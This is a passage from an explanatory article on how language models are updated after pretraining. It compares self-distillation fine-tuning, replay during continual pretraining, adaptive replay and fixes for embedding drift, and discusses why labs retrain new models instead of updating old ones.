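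Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also tested whether on-policy training is necessary to reduce forgetting. In the digit task, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers the model learns to give, and on-policy training is a practical way to find correct answers close to its existing behaviour. They acknowledge that they don't yet know why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the relationship between shift and forgetting holds in the largest models.

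### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers, and often a developer has only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced an on-policy method that learns from such examples. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) relies on the ability of large models to follow an example placed in the prompt. Each training step works as follows:

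1. The model, acting as the student, sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. A second copy, the teacher, sees the question together with the example answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. Its weights are a running average of the student's.
3. At each token of the student's answer, both copies calculate probabilities for the next token.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

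Suppose the student is choosing a tool and assigns a probability of 70% to "search" and 20% to "weather". The teacher, with the example in its prompt, assigns 5% to "search" and 90% to "weather". The training step makes the student more likely to choose "weather", and it changes almost nothing where the student and teacher already agree.

In a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% as the teacher, which is the same model given an example. The example contains the answer, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. More importantly, the teacher's outputs stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

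To test the method on new facts, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and generated questions and answers from them. The "strict" score counts an answer only if every detail is correct. The indirect questions include which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
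|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Continual pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

SDFT's score on indirect questions is striking because edited models handle implied facts so poorly. But the disasters were new events, so the model had no outdated answers to overcome. The continual pretraining result is weak evidence about that method in general, because the model was trained on only a tiny corpus and none of the questions and answers.

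SDFT also outperformed supervised fine-tuning on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Both methods used medical questions whose example answers included no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the model's responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

Because the student writes answers during training, SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, SDFT scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, but four points higher with the 7-billion version and seven points higher with the 14-billion version. The method also had trouble with larger changes of behaviour, such as teaching a model that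 answers directly to reason first.

In the original experiments, SDFT learned each of three skills without significant loss of general ability. Later results are more mixed. *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes a variant, compares SDFT with supervised fine-tuning on six general benchmarks. After training on tool use, SDFT scored higher on all six. After training on science questions, it scored lower on five, and its MMLU score fell from 40.2 to 28.5, compared with 36.4 for supervised fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation, sped up learning on the new task but did not prevent forgetting, so on-policy data is not enough by itself.

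### Replacing outdated facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, including some that change only the prompt. In one test, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage.

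Learning changed facts proved harder. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. With SDFT, the model struggled to learn the changes, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, but only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts also fell. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, adapted best among the methods that change the weights, but it averaged only 1.6 points above the original model.

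SDFT may have performed poorly partly because the researchers adapted it to use the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its earlier answers, including outdated ones. More generally, staying close to the old model's outputs protects existing knowledge but makes it harder to replace a fact, which requires a large shift in the output for that question. Reinforcement learning is also limited here because it can reward a new answer only if the model happens to produce it.

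*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) instead gives the model a periodic "sleep" phase, when it transfers recent knowledge into newly activated weights and then trains on "dreams", which are examples it has generated itself. After learning from 200 passages, the best version correctly answered 46.2% of questions about them without being given the text, compared with 32.0% for plain fine-tuning and 43.2% for SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on self-generated data.

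## Continual pretraining on new text, and why labs retrain

Continual pretraining resumes next-token training of a pretrained model on new text, usually billions of tokens. A developer can use it to move a model's knowledge cutoff forward or add a language, without listing the new facts one by one. In experiments with models of up to 10 billion weights, it nearly matched the results of training a new model on all the old and new text, while using much less computation. Labs still train new models from scratch, but they also reuse old ones more than the word "retrain" suggests.

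### Restarting the learning rate

A finished model is awkward to resume because its learning rate has fallen. A typical pretraining run raises the rate to a peak within the first 1% of training, then lowers it along half a cosine wave:

rate = min + ½ · (max − min) · (1 + cos(π · progress))

Progress runs from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end. With a maximum of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the learning rate is 0.000165 halfway through and a tenth of its peak at the end. The small final steps let the model settle at a low loss, but they are too small for it to learn much from a large new dataset. Developers therefore raise the rate again, which they call re-warming, and then lower it.

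Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) measured the damage from re-warming in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They took a model with 410 million weights trained on the Pile, a large English collection of web pages, books and code, and continued training it on 297 billion tokens of a newer collection, SlimPajama. The higher the new peak learning rate, the better the model learned the new text and the more it forgot of the old. When they re-warmed the same model while continuing on the Pile itself, the loss still rose and had not recovered after 50 billion tokens, so part of the damage comes from the larger steps rather than the new text. A model kept at a low learning rate led for the first 100 billion tokens but ended up worse on SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone.

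### Replay compared with full retraining

Replay offsets much of this loss. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, repeated the switch from the Pile to SlimPajama with models of 405 million and 10 billion weights, using 300 billion tokens of each collection. They also tried a harder switch, from the Pile to 200 billion tokens of German. Replayed text took the place of new text, so 5% replay in the SlimPajama runs meant 15 billion old tokens and 285 billion new ones. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the old and new data together.

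| Model and new text | Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 405M, English | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| 405M, English | Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| 10B, English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 10B, English | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 10B, English | Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 |
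| 405M, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 405M, German | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 405M, German | Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

With replay, the models learned the new text almost as well as without it. Even a 1% share of replayed text lowered the small English model's loss on old text from 2.44 to 2.26. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that continued training matches retraining, and the average of the old and new losses differs by at most about 0.02. But the continued models are consistently slightly better on new text and worse on old text. At 10 billion weights, the continued model's loss on old text is 0.07 higher, so it typically gives the correct token about 7% less probability than the retrained model does.

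Updating requires less training than starting over only if a lab already has the first model. Updating that model with English text took 300 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for training a new one. Including the original run, a lab that updates trains on 600 billion tokens in total, while a lab that retrains uses 900 billion.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest avoiding re-warming by holding the learning rate constant and lowering it only on a copy of the model intended for release. The next round of training resumes from the version saved before the rate fell.

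### Eleven years of monthly updates

We can learn little from one or two updates about a model that needs them for years. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated a much longer sequence. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 114 monthly crawls of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, taken from the public archive Common Crawl. In the longest runs, a 3-billion-weight model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl and then on about 2.9 billion tokens for each later one, in order. They compared this model with a series of seven, one trained from scratch about every two years on all the crawls available by then. Together, the seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, compared with 440 billion for the updated model.

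The recipe that best balanced performance on old and new text used half of each month's tokens for the new crawl and half for replay, spread evenly over all earlier crawls. It also lowered the peak learning rate each round. The table gives the loss on held-out web pages relative to the last retrained model; lower is better.

| Method (3B models) | Total tokens | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
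| Monthly updates, no replay | 440B | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Monthly updates, half replay, falling rate | 440B | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Same recipe, smaller budget | 220B | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Retrained series | 1.16T | −0.003 | 0.037 |

With half replay, the updated model did as well as the retrained series on old months and better on current ones. It led on current months partly because the latest retrained model could be nearly two years old. The updated model also had more training than any single model in the series. The last retrained model was trained on only 220 billion tokens, and with the same number the updated model did worse on both old and current months. Retraining therefore made better use of each token used to train the final model. Updating took less compute overall because it did not repeat the training on the early years for every new model.

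Other protections did less well. Elastic weight consolidation only reduced the excess loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.055, and a KL penalty that tied each month's model to the previous one had no effect. When every month got an equal share of the tokens, the model retained old text, but by the end only 1/114 of the training was on the newest crawl, and the model did worse on current pages.

Despite seeing half as many tokens, the retrained model still did better on general benchmarks, averaging 50.6 across 22 standard tasks compared with 49.3 for the updated model. Li and colleagues also trained the model from the May 2013 crawl on all the later crawls at once, and it averaged 49.9. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from starting on a single old crawl rather than from learning the later ones in sequence.

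Replay helped in some specialist subjects and hurt in others. On documentation for NumPy, a Python library from 1995, it helped, but the updated model's excess loss on current versions was still 0.039, against 0.008 for the retrained series. For PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, replay raised the excess loss from 0.027 to 0.070, because it used part of the training on crawls from before PyTorch existed. Results for answers on the programming site Stack Overflow followed the same pattern as PyTorch, and those for answers about mathematics followed the same pattern as NumPy. On Wikipedia facts, replay made little difference, probably because later crawls repeat much of what earlier ones contained.

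### Replaying what the model is forgetting

A fixed replay share is a compromise between subjects that need it and subjects that don't. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's own losses set the share. Their method scores each candidate passage by how much loss further training could remove:

- For new text, the score is the current model's loss minus the loss of a specialist model already trained on the new text.
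- For old text, the score is the current model's loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten.

Each training batch consists of the passages with the highest scores. Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.5 on a legal passage and the specialist has 2.1, while the current model's loss on an old science passage has risen from 1.7 to 1.9. The legal passage scores 0.4 and the science passage scores 0.2, so the legal passage goes first. Once the model has learned enough law to bring the legal passage's score below 0.2, the science passage goes first. At the start, the model has forgotten nothing, so every old passage scores zero.

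Thede and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text. Their method caused 43% less forgetting than a fixed 10% replay share, and the model learned the new text equally well. When they trained the model on German, the method automatically settled on a replay share of 24%, and most of the replayed text came from the categories the model was forgetting most. The comparison with the fixed share matches the number of training tokens but not the total compute, because the method also needs a specialist model trained to convergence on the new text and has to score twice as many passages as it trains on.

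Replay needs old text, which outside developers usually lack. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and the model produced passages resembling its pretraining text, such as the start of a medical abstract or a Python script. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, penalizing it when its predictions on those passages differed from the original model's. This almost eliminated forgetting on three general benchmarks. Replaying another developer's pretraining data with ordinary next-token training caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because that data was also new to the model.

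Self-generated replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, then tried to improve its Spanish. Its Spanish improved only as its English got worse, whereas a version trained on 20 tokens per weight improved without loss. The third example in the two-weight model had the same effect, because no setting of the weights could fit every example. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models are cheap to run, and this may leave little room for updates.

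### Words that the new text never uses

Some forgetting has a more mechanical cause. A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called an output embedding, and scores the token by comparing that vector with the current hidden state. The gradient for token t's vector is

(P(t) − 1) · h if t is the correct next token, and P(t) · h otherwise

where h is the hidden state. When a model trains on Korean text, most English tokens are never correct. Their gradients are tiny, but they always push the same way, towards a lower score.

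Even tiny gradients can do harm, because most labs have trained language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant ε. If a gradient stays near 10⁻⁷ and ε is the usual 10⁻⁸, the step is 91% of full size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts that step to 0.1% of full size, while a gradient that stays near 10⁻⁴ still produces a half-size step.

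Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, made this change for the output embeddings alone. Across seven models with up to 12 billion weights, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean, the change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting. It generally didn't affect learning, though two of six runs on one model benefited little and learned less. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the change removed 70% of the forgetting, 1% replay removed 28%, and both removed 80%. Undoing the drift after training recovered less than 5%.

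The fix helps when the new text lacks much of the old vocabulary. It removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting when the new text was English instructions, because the damage was elsewhere in the network. A monthly web crawl in the same language contains nearly every common token many times, so the fix would probably do little for updates like those in TiC-LM.

### Why labs start again

Labs rarely explain publicly why they train a new model instead of updating the last one, so most of the reasons usually given are inferences. The most direct reason is that many improvements do not fit old weights. A weight matrix has a fixed shape, and a design with wider layers or a different kind of attention needs different matrices. A new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, breaks the link between each embedding and its token. Developers can convert or extend old weights, but part of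 the model then has to be retrained. Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues both kept one tokenizer throughout, and both list changing it as an open problem. Better data also helps an old model less, because filtering out poor text does not remove what the model already learned from it.

These improvements matter more when research moves quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He was discussing how to limit the pace of AI development, but it is a reasonable inference that labs have less reason to keep old weights if a new run can use a year of better methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated from OpenAI's figures that the loss of its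 base models (models before post-training) fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later pace, a year-old base model is about seven times as far behind the newest one as it was at the earlier pace. The trend alone does not show which of those models started from random weights.

New runs also cost less than outsiders often assume. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That weakens the financial case for updating old weights instead of retraining, though such runs are still expensive.

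Two other common explanations, safety work and retrieval, are weaker because they are reasons to release updates less often, whichever way the lab produces them. A lab has to repeat post-training and safety tests whether it changes an existing base model or trains a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also erode a model's safety training. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in early 2026 that for a model that keeps learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Retrieval already supplies recent facts through web search, which makes either kind of update less urgent.

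### Models that labs did not start again

Developers can add new material to a model by continuing its pretraining with only some of the older data. Transformer's article states that they must retrain the model on everything it already learned plus the new material, but a reader objected that continued pretraining with some older data is still incremental. In 2024 DeepSeek took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before its learning rate had decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, 30% of them replayed from older data. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the resulting model wrote much better code and kept most of its general language ability. The update was about 20 times as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues ran themselves. In 2025 DeepSeek similarly made V3.1 by continuing to train the base checkpoint of V3.

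Labs also seem to issue several releases from one pretrained base. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists nearly equal pretraining losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. For OpenAI's models, the losses were about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, while the index rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. A shared base would explain the similar losses, but separately trained models can also reach the same loss, so the figures only suggest reuse. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Post-training therefore produced large gains without a better base.

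Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies this for open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose bases predicted text equally well, capability scores still rose at about half the rate at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). It is uncertain whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

Cursor's developers have updated a deployed model far more often than any of these labs. In 2025 they said that they trained Tab, the coding tool's model for suggesting the next edit, on whether users accepted its suggestions, and that they released new versions frequently. Tab does one narrow task, and each user's response gives immediate feedback on a suggestion. A general assistant rarely gets such clear feedback, and an update that improves it at one task can make it worse at another.
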